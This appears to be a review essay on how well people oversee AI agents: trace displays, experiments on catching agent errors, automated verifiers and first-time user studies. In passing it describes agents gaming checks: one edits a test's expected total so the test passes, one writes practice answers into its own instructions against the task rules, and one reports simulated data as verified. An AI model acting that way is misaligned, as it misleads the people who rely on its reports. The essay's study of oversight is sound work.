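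Gao and colleagues also checked the accuracy of the graph, which a second model builds from the agent's reports by inferring which steps depended on which. The experts judged 120 of 125 links correct. Among the failures, the model sometimes left out a preparatory step that a later experiment needed, or attached a new line of work to the end of an unrelated one, so that independent branches looked like a single sequence. Someone tracing a cause follows links one after another, so even one wrong link can lead to the wrong explanation. A terminal log is harder to read, but it has no inferred links that could be wrong.

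### Experiments with written reasoning

Two larger or more detailed experiments used a model's written reasoning instead of a record of actions. They are useful because they separate some features that the agent tools combine.

In *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), 18 people read how a model had solved three short puzzles, one shown as plain text, one as expandable blocks and one as a timeline. People wrote better summaries of the model's approach with the blocks or the timeline, but they did not finish significantly faster. They were also no better at judging whether the final answer was right: 17 of 18 judged correctly with plain text, 17 with blocks and 16 with the timeline. The puzzles were easy, which left little room for improvement. Still, the result shows that people can understand better how a model worked without getting better at checking its answer.

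Felder and colleagues had also tested a graph of linked points with four experts, but dropped it before the main study. The lines crossed in dense traces, and most of the experts preferred a layout with an obvious reading order. VibeTrace's graph may have avoided these problems because it divides the run into cards and because the experiment used short excerpts. Drawing a trace as a graph does not always make it easier to read.

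*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 125 students each judged whether ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. Different groups saw the solutions as plain text, text presented one step at a time, lines resembling computer code, or a graph. Students were right 73.5 percent of the time with plain text and 85.6 percent with the graph. But nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90 percent, above every group's average.

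How often students found the faulty step is a better measure, because giving every solution the same verdict does not help them find it. They found it 66.1 percent of the time with plain text, 79.3 percent with text shown one step at a time, and 85.2 percent with the graph. The three interactive formats did not differ reliably in how often students reached the right verdict, and all three put a short summary of the problem's figures beside the solution. Much of the benefit may therefore come from dividing the text into steps and keeping the relevant facts in view, which a chat interface could also do. The statistics should be treated with some caution because the paper prints the same overall test result for verdicts, faulty steps and times, which is very unlikely to be right for all three.

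### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

Users can also ask questions about the data instead of reading through it. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard for a simulated factory. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, looked up and calculated figures from the same data the dashboard showed in charts and tables. Twenty people, 18 of them with a background in computer science, did two tasks with each interface, so ten people used each interface for each task.

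| Task | Time with the chatbot, compared with the dashboard | Accuracy with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Find the day in February with the highest energy use | 41 percent less | The same |
| Find how long one machine stood idle in a given week | 8 percent more; could be chance | 40 percentage points higher; could be chance |
| Choose the machine that would save most from an automatic power-down | 46 percent less | Higher |
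| Choose the best sequence of machines for an urgent order | 30 percent more; could be chance | No clear difference |

The first two tasks were simple searches, and the last two required people to combine several figures. Figliè and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Speier and Morris in which people were more accurate with text queries on simple tasks and did better with a visual interface on complex ones. In this experiment, by contrast, the chatbot had a clear advantage on one simple and one complex task, and no clear advantage on the other two. Participants reported less mental effort with the chatbot on every task, but only the difference on the first task was statistically reliable.

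For speed, 15 participants would choose the chatbot and 3 the dashboard. When they needed high confidence in the information, 18 would choose the dashboard and nobody the chatbot, while 2 had no preference. In interviews, people said they trusted the dashboard more because they could see the underlying figures. Some had asked the chatbot the same question again to check whether its answer would change.

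The comparison is only indirect evidence about agent traces. People used the chatbot to find figures about a factory's machines, not to follow or audit what the chatbot itself had done. It gave answers without showing the data, whereas a chat interface for following an agent shows a sequence of actions. The closest equivalent is asking an agent about its own run, and Yang and colleagues found that many of the reports agents gave on their own work were unreliable.

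The results may also be specific to these two products. The researchers had built the chatbot, and one of them holds a senior position at Zerynth, which makes the dashboard. Some participants found the dashboard hard to use because it was new to them, a problem that would shrink with practice.

The conflict between convenience and evidence does carry over. A developer could ask the agent in the invented run, "Did you change any tests?" and might get a quick, truthful answer, but would still want to see the list of changed files to be confident of it.

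### Answering a question and noticing an error

VibeTrace, AgentGUI, Graphectory Viewer and Graph of Trace were all tested by the people who built them. That is normal for a new design, and there is no sign that anyone misreported a result. But people who know a display well tend to think of questions it answers well, even when they try to be fair. A stronger test would have other people write the questions from the raw record before seeing either interface. It would also compare the new tool with the best available log, including search and a list of changed files, because readers with only raw terminal text are at an avoidable disadvantage.

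A good dedicated display probably speeds up finding things in a trace. VibeTrace and AgentGUI both made readers faster without making them less accurate, with different agents, runs and questions. Because the samples were small, the size of the benefit is less certain than its existence. It is unknown how much such a display would help an experienced programmer with a week's practice and a run of several hundred actions.

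The other weakness, which more participants would not fix, is that every reader had a question to answer. Suppose a quiz about the invented run asked, "Which action made the test pass at event 10?" Readers would learn from the question that the pass needs explaining and that the explanation comes before event 10. If the quiz were multiple choice, "the agent changed the expected total" would probably be one of the options. Most readers would answer correctly with either display, and a graph might save them half a minute.

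The developer who receives the message at event 12 has no such question. To find the fault, they have to doubt the result, decide where to look, recognise that the edit to the test file is suspicious, and know or look up the discount rule. A reader with a set question already has a reason to doubt the result and often knows where to look. Cognitive fit theory has the same limit, because it describes how well a display suits a task the reader already has.

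Getting answers faster could lead developers to notice more or less. A developer who needs 44 seconds for a question instead of 100 might use the time saved to check something else. But a reader who jumps straight to one answer sees fewer other lines, and could miss event 9, which they might have come across by accident in a scrolling log. Yan and colleagues observed that VibeTrace's users tended to look for answers to particular questions rather than read the whole history, so this possibility is worth testing.

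AgentGUI's material would have suited such a test. In one of the four runs, the agent wrote the answers to its practice questions into the instructions it was supposed to be improving, which the task forbade. It scored 100 percent on the practice questions and 42 percent on the final test. In another run of the same task, the agent noticed it was doing this and rewrote the instructions. Researchers could give people one of these runs, ask only whether they would accept the work, and record who objected and why. Experiments with Magentic-UI, an interface for agents that use the web, come closer to this because they measured error detection itself.

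Such a test would need plenty of sound runs as well as faulty ones. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study soon had reason to expect an error in almost every solution, whereas a developer whose agent is usually right does not. People who see mostly sound work may stop looking carefully, and people who have learned to be suspicious may reject good work. An experiment has to count both missed errors and wrongly rejected runs to show whether a display improves judgement or only makes its readers more suspicious.

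## Experiments on catching an agent's errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people catch errors made by Magentic-UI, an agent that uses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both of the first two. Participants missed many errors. A redesigned display may have helped them find errors sooner, but they didn't find more of them, and they were more confident about the wrong answers they accepted.

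### Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of the same name, a free research prototype for studying how people and agents work together. Half of the main screen shows the agent's text updates and a box where the user can type. The other half shows the browser the agent is controlling. A narrow side panel lists the user's other tasks.

Before starting, the agent proposes a plan in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes in the chat box, and press a button to accept. During the run, the user can pause the agent or take over the browser, and the agent must ask for approval before an action it cannot reverse, such as a payment. When the agent finishes a step, the program collapses that step's actions into a summary. The program also saves screenshots, which the user can open from an icon beside the matching action.

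Magentic-UI is therefore a dedicated interface with a chat inside it. None of the three studies compared it with a plain chat window.

### Errors that the agent made and the user missed

In the first study, participants gave Magentic-UI three tasks to run at the same time. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then checked the results, leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

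| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site in a file | 5 of 10 |
| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The only failure with the pizza came from a participant who had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed a log entry that the basket held three items, although the browser on the other half of the screen showed two.

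In the aquarium task, the agent calculates how much a family would save by buying passes instead of tickets. The family has two adults and children aged five and two, and plans four visits a year. The agent has to find the price of each ticket and pass, multiply the ticket prices by four and subtract the cost of the passes. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it instead. If the estimate for one child was $5 too high, for example, the saving would be $20 too high. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of those three got the right answer.

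The agent had also made choices that the task left open. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted different calculations: an average, the highest price or weekend prices only. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents can get other prices. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

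These totals measure the combined performance of the agent and the user, so they mostly show how often the agent failed and nobody corrected it. The guessed ticket price is the clearest measure of whether users notice errors, and it comes from six people who were supervising several tasks at once.

### The reasonable-process effect

For the second study, the researchers designed three ways to summarise a finished run:

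- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows, and clicking on a box opened a screenshot.
- The citation design was a short written justification of the answer, in which underlined phrases opened the screenshots that supported them.
- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For a question about museum passes, one assumption was that the family would bring no guests.

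The researchers wrote all the summaries by hand but followed the agent's account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the specification showed a tick for it.

Participants judged three finished runs with each design, two of them wrong and one right. They could also answer that they had too little information to decide, and the researchers accepted that answer as correct for some tasks.

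| Design | Correct verdicts on wrong outputs | Correct verdicts on right outputs | Average time on wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The percentages for wrong outputs correspond to 9, 12 and 15 verdicts out of 23, so six verdicts separate the best design from the worst. Each design also had its own tasks, which may explain some of the gap. The ranking justifies testing the specification further, but does not establish that it works better.

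The explanations people gave for their mistakes are more informative. Six of the 12 participants said they accepted an agent's wrong output (called overreliance) because its process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A process that is sensible in outline can still contain a mistake in one step, and a summary of the outline hides it. In the invented run, a flowchart of the three planned steps would reassure the developer without showing the edit to the test file.

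People make a similar mistake with chatbots. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who mainly used chatbots were confident even when their accuracy was low. Several of them considered a chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

People also use the process to find errors, so hiding it would not solve the problem. One participant rejected a wrong answer after seeing that the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, which the task required. Others felt lost when they had only the specification. Participants went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation design. That extra reading may partly explain why the specification took longest and did best.

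### Requirements linked to evidence

The third study tested a new interface that combined the specification with the trace. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark each one it had not settled, and a red cross each one it had contradicted. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the highlighted passage in the trace and the matching part of a screenshot. For comparison, the researchers rebuilt Magentic-UI's usual trace display without the chat or the live browser.

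Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with each display. Half of the outputs were wrong. Participants could search the web freely and were asked to take about five minutes per run.

| Measure | Usual display | New interface | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
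| Average confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The interval for time includes zero, so the 41-second saving could be due to chance. The interval for accuracy is so wide that the new interface could have made people's verdicts moderately worse or much better. Only the rise in confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. The calculation also treats the two sets of answers as coming from different people, although the same twelve people gave both.

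The accuracy gain of four percentage points is even less impressive than it looks, because participants gave only 48 verdicts with each display and the difference is two verdicts. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with each display. The whole gain came from correct outputs, two of which participants had wrongly rejected with the usual display.

With the usual display, people who accepted a correct output averaged 5.0 for confidence, and people who accepted a wrong one averaged 3.6, so low confidence was a useful warning of an error. With the new interface the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, and confidence no longer gave that warning. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks caused the change. Some ticks were wrong because they repeated the agent's mistaken claims. One participant reasoned that the steps, the requirements and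 the assumptions all made sense, so the result had to be correct.

The invented run would probably get a tick on every item, because the failing test now passes and so do all the others. But the developer also needs to see that the agent assumed the test's expected total was wrong. The agent never wrote that assumption down, so a list built from its account would leave it out.

### Other experiments with wrong outputs

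The most detailed evidence from programming comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed six short Python tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

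Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they left in, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did something beyond running the supplied checks, but often it could not have exposed the fault. In one task, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges, and the planted defect made it ignore refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not have revealed the defect, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, since the total should be zero.

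| How far people got | Cases |
|---|---|
| All silent defects | 71 |
| Did some checking of their own | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

People fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest loss was the 25 cases in which people checked something, but not a risk that mattered for the task. A better display of the agent's actions might not help much in those cases, because the user has to think of the refund.

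Participants fixed 8 percent of the hardest defects and 75 percent of the easiest, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent and beginners 17 percent, but those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with agents made no detectable difference.

Errors that agents make by themselves are harder to study, because nobody knows in advance how many there are. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) follows a team of agents and a human colleague through three laboratory experiments. The person detected 12, 12 and 26 percent of the errors that the subordinate agents introduced. The lead agent caught between 41 and 48 percent of all errors in each experiment, which left fewer for the person to find, so the person's low percentages do not mean that they overlooked all the rest.

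People did better in one experiment where they watched an agent live. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) used websites designed to manipulate visitors, and in 14 of 16 tasks people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. They avoided it by being cautious, often ending the task unfinished as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the full terms and conditions. The screen was split between the agent's written plan and its live actions, as in Magentic-UI, and eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions as they did.

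### The cost of checking

An agent saves its user time only if writing the request, checking the result and redoing failed work together take less time than doing the task by hand. In the following calculation, writing the request takes one minute and one result in four is wrong. The user catches every wrong result and redoes that task by hand. Times are in minutes.

| Task by hand | Checking | Redoing, on average | Total with the agent | Time saved |
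|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 13.5 | −3.5 |
| 60 | 4 | 15 | 20 | 40 |
| 60 | 30 | 15 | 46 | 14 |

If reviewing the trace takes as long as doing the task, delegating the task saves no time, even if the agent is never wrong, and the user has also spent a minute on the request. Agents therefore help most with tasks that take much longer to do than to check.

In the third study of Magentic-UI, people took just under four minutes to check each run and caught only 13 of 24 errors. If one result in four were wrong, a user checking at those rates would catch an error in about one run in seven, or one for roughly every half hour of checking. The new interface shortened the average review by 12 seconds, which would cut about a minute and a half from that half hour. The study's conditions were artificial, so the figures are only a guide, but they explain why sensible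 people stop checking. Half an hour of checking is worthwhile if it stops a wrong price from reaching every customer of a shop, but not if it only finds a missing tuna recipe.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) gives the user three options: doing the task alone, accepting the AI's answer unchecked, or using the answer and verifying it. In its simulation, overreliance spreads as people stop verifying answers and just accept them. Experiments also suggest that the effort of checking affects how much people rely on AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations of an AI's answer reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Similarly, one of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants checked lightly because the tasks felt low-stakes.

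It is often easiest to check the agent's result instead of its trace. The developer in the invented run could work out the price of one order by hand and compare it with what the repaired program charges. This takes seconds and exposes the fault, however the screen displays the agent's twelve events.

### Why faster reading did not mean more errors caught

Yan and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both measured gains in reading speed using set questions with an answer somewhere in the trace. But the evidence that an agent's work is wrong may lie outside the trace. In the tuna task, the agent usually failed because it never scrolled down to the recipe site's appetiser section. A clearer record of the pages it read would not list the recipes it missed. One participant in the third study could check individual facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete.

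This also helps explain why the students tested by Zhou and colleagues found more errors with interactive displays, which showed both the faulty step and the figures needed to check it.

Missing information cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds that in 72 percent of the failed runs it examined, the trace contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. In one run, an agent assigned to verify the results noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. A careful reader could in principle have caught most of these failures. But the evidence was one line among many, not marked as important, and recognising its significance is a separate skill from finding it. In five of Dissanayake and colleagues' cases, people ran a test that exposed the defect,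 looked at the result and did not see what it meant.

The experiments also differ in ways unrelated to reading. Participants in the third study could do the task themselves in a browser, and many did, which would shrink any difference between the displays. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. It also compared one dedicated interface with another, and Dissanayake and colleagues used a single interface throughout. None of these experiments tested whether people catch errors better in a dedicated interface than in a plain chat log.

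### Making people think before they accept

If people accept wrong work because it looks reasonable, an interface could make them stop and think. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function. A common version makes the user commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing functions reduce overreliance more dependably than explanations do when people make single decisions. But three versions failed to reduce bias in an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

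In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from an AI. They planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, a second had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth only pressed a button to continue.

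People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who answered the what-if question. Neither group differed reliably from the people who only pressed the button and answered no questions, which is the comparison a designer needs. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of a correct verdict were less than half those of the no-question group. This contradicts the raw results, in which the assumptions group was the most accurate. The adjusted analysis also reverses the raw finding that tasks with planted errors were harder, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards, in which case the result would favour the questions. As published, the experiment does not show that the questions work better than none.

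Hiding the AI's answer can make people less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. People who saw the model's answers did much better when the model was right, but when it was wrong they adopted its answer more than half the time. People who worked on parts of each question without seeing the model's answers showed less sign of overreliance. However, they were 25 percentage points less accurate than the first group when the model was right, and not reliably more accurate when it was wrong.

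Feedback on past mistakes looks more promising. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. The number of people who did some checking hardly changed, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the improvement may be due to practice or to participants guessing that the study contained traps.

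People also seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. If the pattern is real, people supervising an agent that is usually right may be less likely to catch its silent defects.

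### Better specifications and automated checkers

The third study may have tested a weak specification. Some of its ticks were wrong, and a list that checked the agent's claims independently might have raised accuracy. But people wrote that list by hand, and a product would need software to write it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports several ways this can go wrong. When a language model writes the requirements, it often invents some that the user never stated. If it writes them after seeing the run, it tends to fit them to what the agent did. One faulty requirement can also cause errors in the ones that depend on it.

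Their solution, the Universal Verifier, writes its requirements from the task alone. It then checks each one against the most relevant screenshots, and relies on the screenshots when they contradict the agent's claims. It scores the agent's process separately from the outcome, so a failed task cannot pass just because the process was sensible. It also checks for side effects that the user did not request. In the invented run, a code checker that included this step could flag the edit to the test file even if no one had written a requirement about it.

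On two sets of runs that people had labelled, the Universal Verifier accepted 1 percent of the failures in the first set and 8 percent in the second, far fewer than older checkers did. It also rejected about a third of the successes. Suppose a user has 100 finished runs, 20 of them wrong, and the checker performs as it did on the second set.

| | Passed by the checker | Rejected by the checker |
|---|---|---|
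| 80 correct runs | 55 | 25 |
| 20 wrong runs | 2 | 18 |

The user could accept the 57 passed runs with only about two errors among them, a large improvement on accepting all 100. A person would still need to look at the other 43, more than half of which would be correct.

This is probably the right balance between missed errors and false alarms. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool that marks faulty steps in a model's reasoning, argues that a missed error is worse for the user than a false alarm. A false alarm makes the user check one marked place, while a missed error either misleads them or leaves them to search the whole text.

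A checker can also inspect what the agent left behind. The one in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) opens files, databases and applications after the run, and does not treat the agent's completion message as proof. It wrongly passed 7.7 percent of failed runs on phone tasks and 13.9 percent on desktop tasks, about half the rates of a model that judged each recorded run once. It gave no verdict on roughly a fifth of runs in each set. In the invented run, such a checker would catch the fault if it priced an order using the discount rule, but would miss it if it only ran the 212 tests again.

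Rosset and colleagues found some direct evidence that a checker helps people notice errors. They asked paid reviewers to judge runs, then showed them the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning. The reviewers changed 16.6 percent of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues interpret these changes as failures the reviewers had missed. In some cases, the reviewers may instead have deferred to the verifier's confident verdict, and the experiment had no independent answer key to distinguish the two.

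So automated checkers could close much of the gap where the task has a definite right answer. The aquarium task doesn't have one until somebody supplies the missing facts. No checker can determine from a trace whether the family lives in Washington State or prefers to visit at weekends. The agent has to ask, or the display has to show the agent's assumption next to the total before the family buys the passes.

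## First-time users observed with a chat-led agent and a workspace agent

Most people in the experiments so far were programmers, students or employees of a technology firm. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who had never used an agent try two of them, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Operator worked mainly through a chat, while Manus showed a chat beside a live view of the agent's computer. Participants generally liked both, but many had trouble working out what the agent was doing or why it had stopped. Both products have changed a lot since the paper first appeared in September 2025.

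### Operator and Manus as tested

Operator opened with a text box and a grid of cards showing example tasks. After the first request, the page turned into an ordinary chat. A pulsing circle showed that Operator was processing the request, and each reply appeared all at once, even if it filled several screens. When Operator used a web browser, a small preview of it appeared in the chat, and the user could enlarge the preview to nearly three-quarters of the screen. A "Take Over" button let the user control the browser. Before Operator resumed, it asked the user to record what they had changed.

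Manus's interface had three columns. The left listed past tasks, the middle held the chat, and the right showed the agent's computer live, with a progress checklist and a dial for replaying earlier moments. Manus outlined its steps at the start, then logged every action in the chat, with links to the search results and screens involved. Users could send more messages while it worked and could take over its computer.

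Manus was clearly a dedicated interface and Operator was close to a plain chat, but both had a chat, a live picture of the agent's screen and a takeover button. For following a run, Manus mainly added an action log, a checklist and a replay.

### The sessions and the usability scores

Each participant joined a one-hour video call and did two tasks of up to 20 minutes each. The three possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Seven people did the same task twice, once with each agent. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the interviewer occasionally asked what they thought was happening.

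All 31 participants were new to agents, but 20 used chatbots or similar tools daily or almost daily. The interviewer introduced each agent as a tool for talking to an AI assistant, "similar to ChatGPT", and the script didn't mention that the user might have to take over the agent's computer. Many people probably first encounter agents this way, but the introduction may have added to the confusion.

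After each task, participants filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire that gives a score from 0 to 100.

| Task | Operator | Manus | Manus minus Operator (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a holiday | 88.8 | 78.0 | −10.8 (−21.1 to −0.4) |
| Budgeting | 84.2 | 71.2 | −12.9 (−32.6 to 6.8) |
| Making slides | 69.8 | 90.6 | 20.8 (5.4 to 36.2) |

The budgeting difference could be due to chance. The holiday difference is also doubtful, because making three comparisons raises the odds of finding a gap by chance, and only the slides difference would remain statistically significant after the usual correction. Across all 62 ratings, both agents average about 81.

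Even the slides result is weak evidence about the two displays. Operator had no slide-making tool of its own, so it tried to use online presentation software, which often blocked it, possibly because of defences against bots. Manus made the slides itself. Users would rate finished slides above a stalled browser with either display. On the other tasks, Operator's shorter answers may have helped it, but answer length also depends on the agent as much as on the interface. To isolate the display's effect, researchers would have to show the same agent's run in both displays, as Yan and colleagues did when they compared a graph with a terminal log.

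Participants also tended to score the agents generously, even when a task failed. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error. Shome and colleagues suggest that novelty may explain part of this generosity. A user who did not notice that anything had gone wrong would also be likely to give a high score.

### Too much log and too few landmarks

Participants differed in how much of the agent's work they wanted to see. Some wanted only the finished result, and one of them described the output as "almost an overwhelming amount of information". Others wanted progress reports to monitor the agent. One participant wondered whether the agent would work faster if it hid its logs.

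People in both groups found the logs hard to read because the entries all had the same format and the important steps were hard to pick out from routine ones. Removing half the entries would help with checking only if the important steps remained.

Someone who wants less text can still want to know what the agent is doing. The participant who felt overwhelmed also watched an agent "circling" because it could not get access to something it needed, and regretted not having done more to troubleshoot. A good display for that person would have shown little while the work went well and made it obvious when the work stalled. Shome and colleagues recommend progressive disclosure but did not test it, so whether one layered display can serve both groups remains an open question.

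Think-aloud sessions are a good way to learn how people interpret what they see, but they cannot show how often people would check on an agent. Participants had agreed to spend the hour watching one, and the interviewer kept asking about its progress. At home, someone planning a holiday might start the agent and leave to cook dinner. The sessions also cannot show what people would want after a month of use, when the novelty has gone and they know which steps tend to fail. Records of experienced users' behaviour are better evidence on both points.

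### Failures that looked like waiting

Operator generally froze without an error message or advice when a website blocked it. Many participants did not realise that it had failed. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings, or themselves. One participant said "I didn't realize it was failing" and added that this might be due to their own ignorance of the product.

That participant used generative AI less than once a month, the least of anyone in the study. One person is weak evidence, but most participants used chatbots daily, so the wider public would probably have more trouble than they did.

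The interviews may also understate how often users miss a failure. When an agent stopped making progress, the interviewer asked participants what they thought had happened and how they might recover. The interviewer gave no instructions, but participants could infer from the question that something was wrong. Without it, some would presumably have kept waiting, so the sessions cannot establish the true rate.

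Shome and colleagues recommend that agents distinguish work that is complete, blocked or uncertain. A short status line could show this to someone who never opens the log. Getting the status right is difficult because some agents in the study repeated the same unproductive steps without recognising that they were stuck. Such an agent would report that it was still working. The harness could count repeated actions and issue an alert without relying on the model's report of its own progress.

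Wrong results are harder to flag than stalled ones. In the budgeting task, Manus recommended courses that did not exist. One participant noticed, and would have preferred the agent to admit it didn't know or link to a place to look. The researchers did not plant errors or measure how many wrong details participants accepted, so the study does not show whether Manus's fuller log helped anyone catch errors.

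### Misreading the controls

During the slides task, Operator repeatedly prompted people to press "Take Over" and sign in to Google Slides. They were meant to enter a password and then hand the browser back, but some thought they were being asked to make the slides. One complained that it was like giving someone a job and having them throw it back.

The mistake is understandable because the participant expected to see an outline before being asked to log in, and did not know that Operator depended on another company's website to make slides. The label also covers several situations. Manus's help pages give two reasons for taking over: the agent needs assistance, or the user wants to intervene. With a request such as "Sign in to Google Slides, then I'll make the slides", the user would know what to do and what happens next.

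People were also unsure about interrupting. Several wanted a way to pause or stop an agent that was going wrong. Manus displayed a message inviting further instructions while it worked, but some participants missed it, and others hesitated because they feared that a new message would derail the agent or lose its progress. With a chat box, the user only has to type to interrupt, but a newcomer also needs to know what will happen to the work already done.

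This uncertainty started with the first request. Some people believed they had to break the task into steps and typed only the first, which the agent treated as the whole job. Others wrote long, detailed requests because they felt they had one chance to get it right. A proposed plan that the user could edit would have exposed the misunderstanding before the agent spent 15 minutes on it. It would also have given the agent an opportunity to ask about preferences. One participant complained that the agent had never asked whether they wanted one bed or two, or a room overlooking the pool.

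### Seeing the work without being able to judge it

Manus wrote its slides in HTML, the code that web pages are made of, which surprised a participant who had expected ordinary presentation software. When Operator also used programming tools, another participant felt left out of the process and doubted that it would succeed. Both participants could see the agents' work, but not in a form they could judge.

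Most of the displays in the earlier experiments are designed for readers who understand the agent's tools. Suppose the shop's owner, who cannot program, had asked for the repair in the invented run. A list of changed files would show the owner two unfamiliar names, and opening the files would show code. But the owner knows the shop's prices, and would see at once that the discount was missing if the display read "Test order: $40 of goods, $5 shipping, customer pays $45". For people who don't know the agent's field, a display has to translate the work into terms they can check. That translation has to come from running the program, because the agent's own summary was wrong.

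Participants could check slides by looking at them, but had trouble getting the agent to change them. One asked it to remove a block of text, which seemed to take longer than creating the other seven slides. Several wanted to edit the slides directly because they could not describe what they wanted more precisely than "better images" or "less text-heavy". Some preferred to start again. A workspace where users can select and change the result has an advantage over a chat here, although it helps them correct the work more than follow it.

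### What became of the two products

OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent in 2025. *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, a Decoder article citing The Information, says the product began with four million weekly paying users and fell below one million within months. Some users could not work out what it was for or did not know it existed. Slow speed, poor reliability and security problems also contributed, so the interface alone does not explain the decline. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now says the product is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work.

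In ChatGPT Work, the agent can use a browser on a remote computer, and the user follows its progress in the conversation. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes two changes that address problems in the study. The agent asks the user to take over when it gets stuck, and signing in has its own form, separate from taking control of the browser. The form should prevent the misunderstanding over Google Slides. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, a reviewer who tried the form the day after its launch could not get it to work at all in a Mac browser. At times the agent asked the reviewer to take over a frozen screen. On a phone, the reviewer signed in to two sites, one of them after several puzzles meant to keep bots out.

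Manus has moved towards chat and workspaces at the same time. In *What we saw in the past three months*, the company reported that many users did not know what complex task to assign, and that it had added a familiar chat mode and guides for beginners. In February 2026 it launched agents that people use entirely through messaging apps (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). Meta bought the company in December 2025, but the Chinese government ordered them to undo the deal, and Manus resumed independent operations in September 2026.

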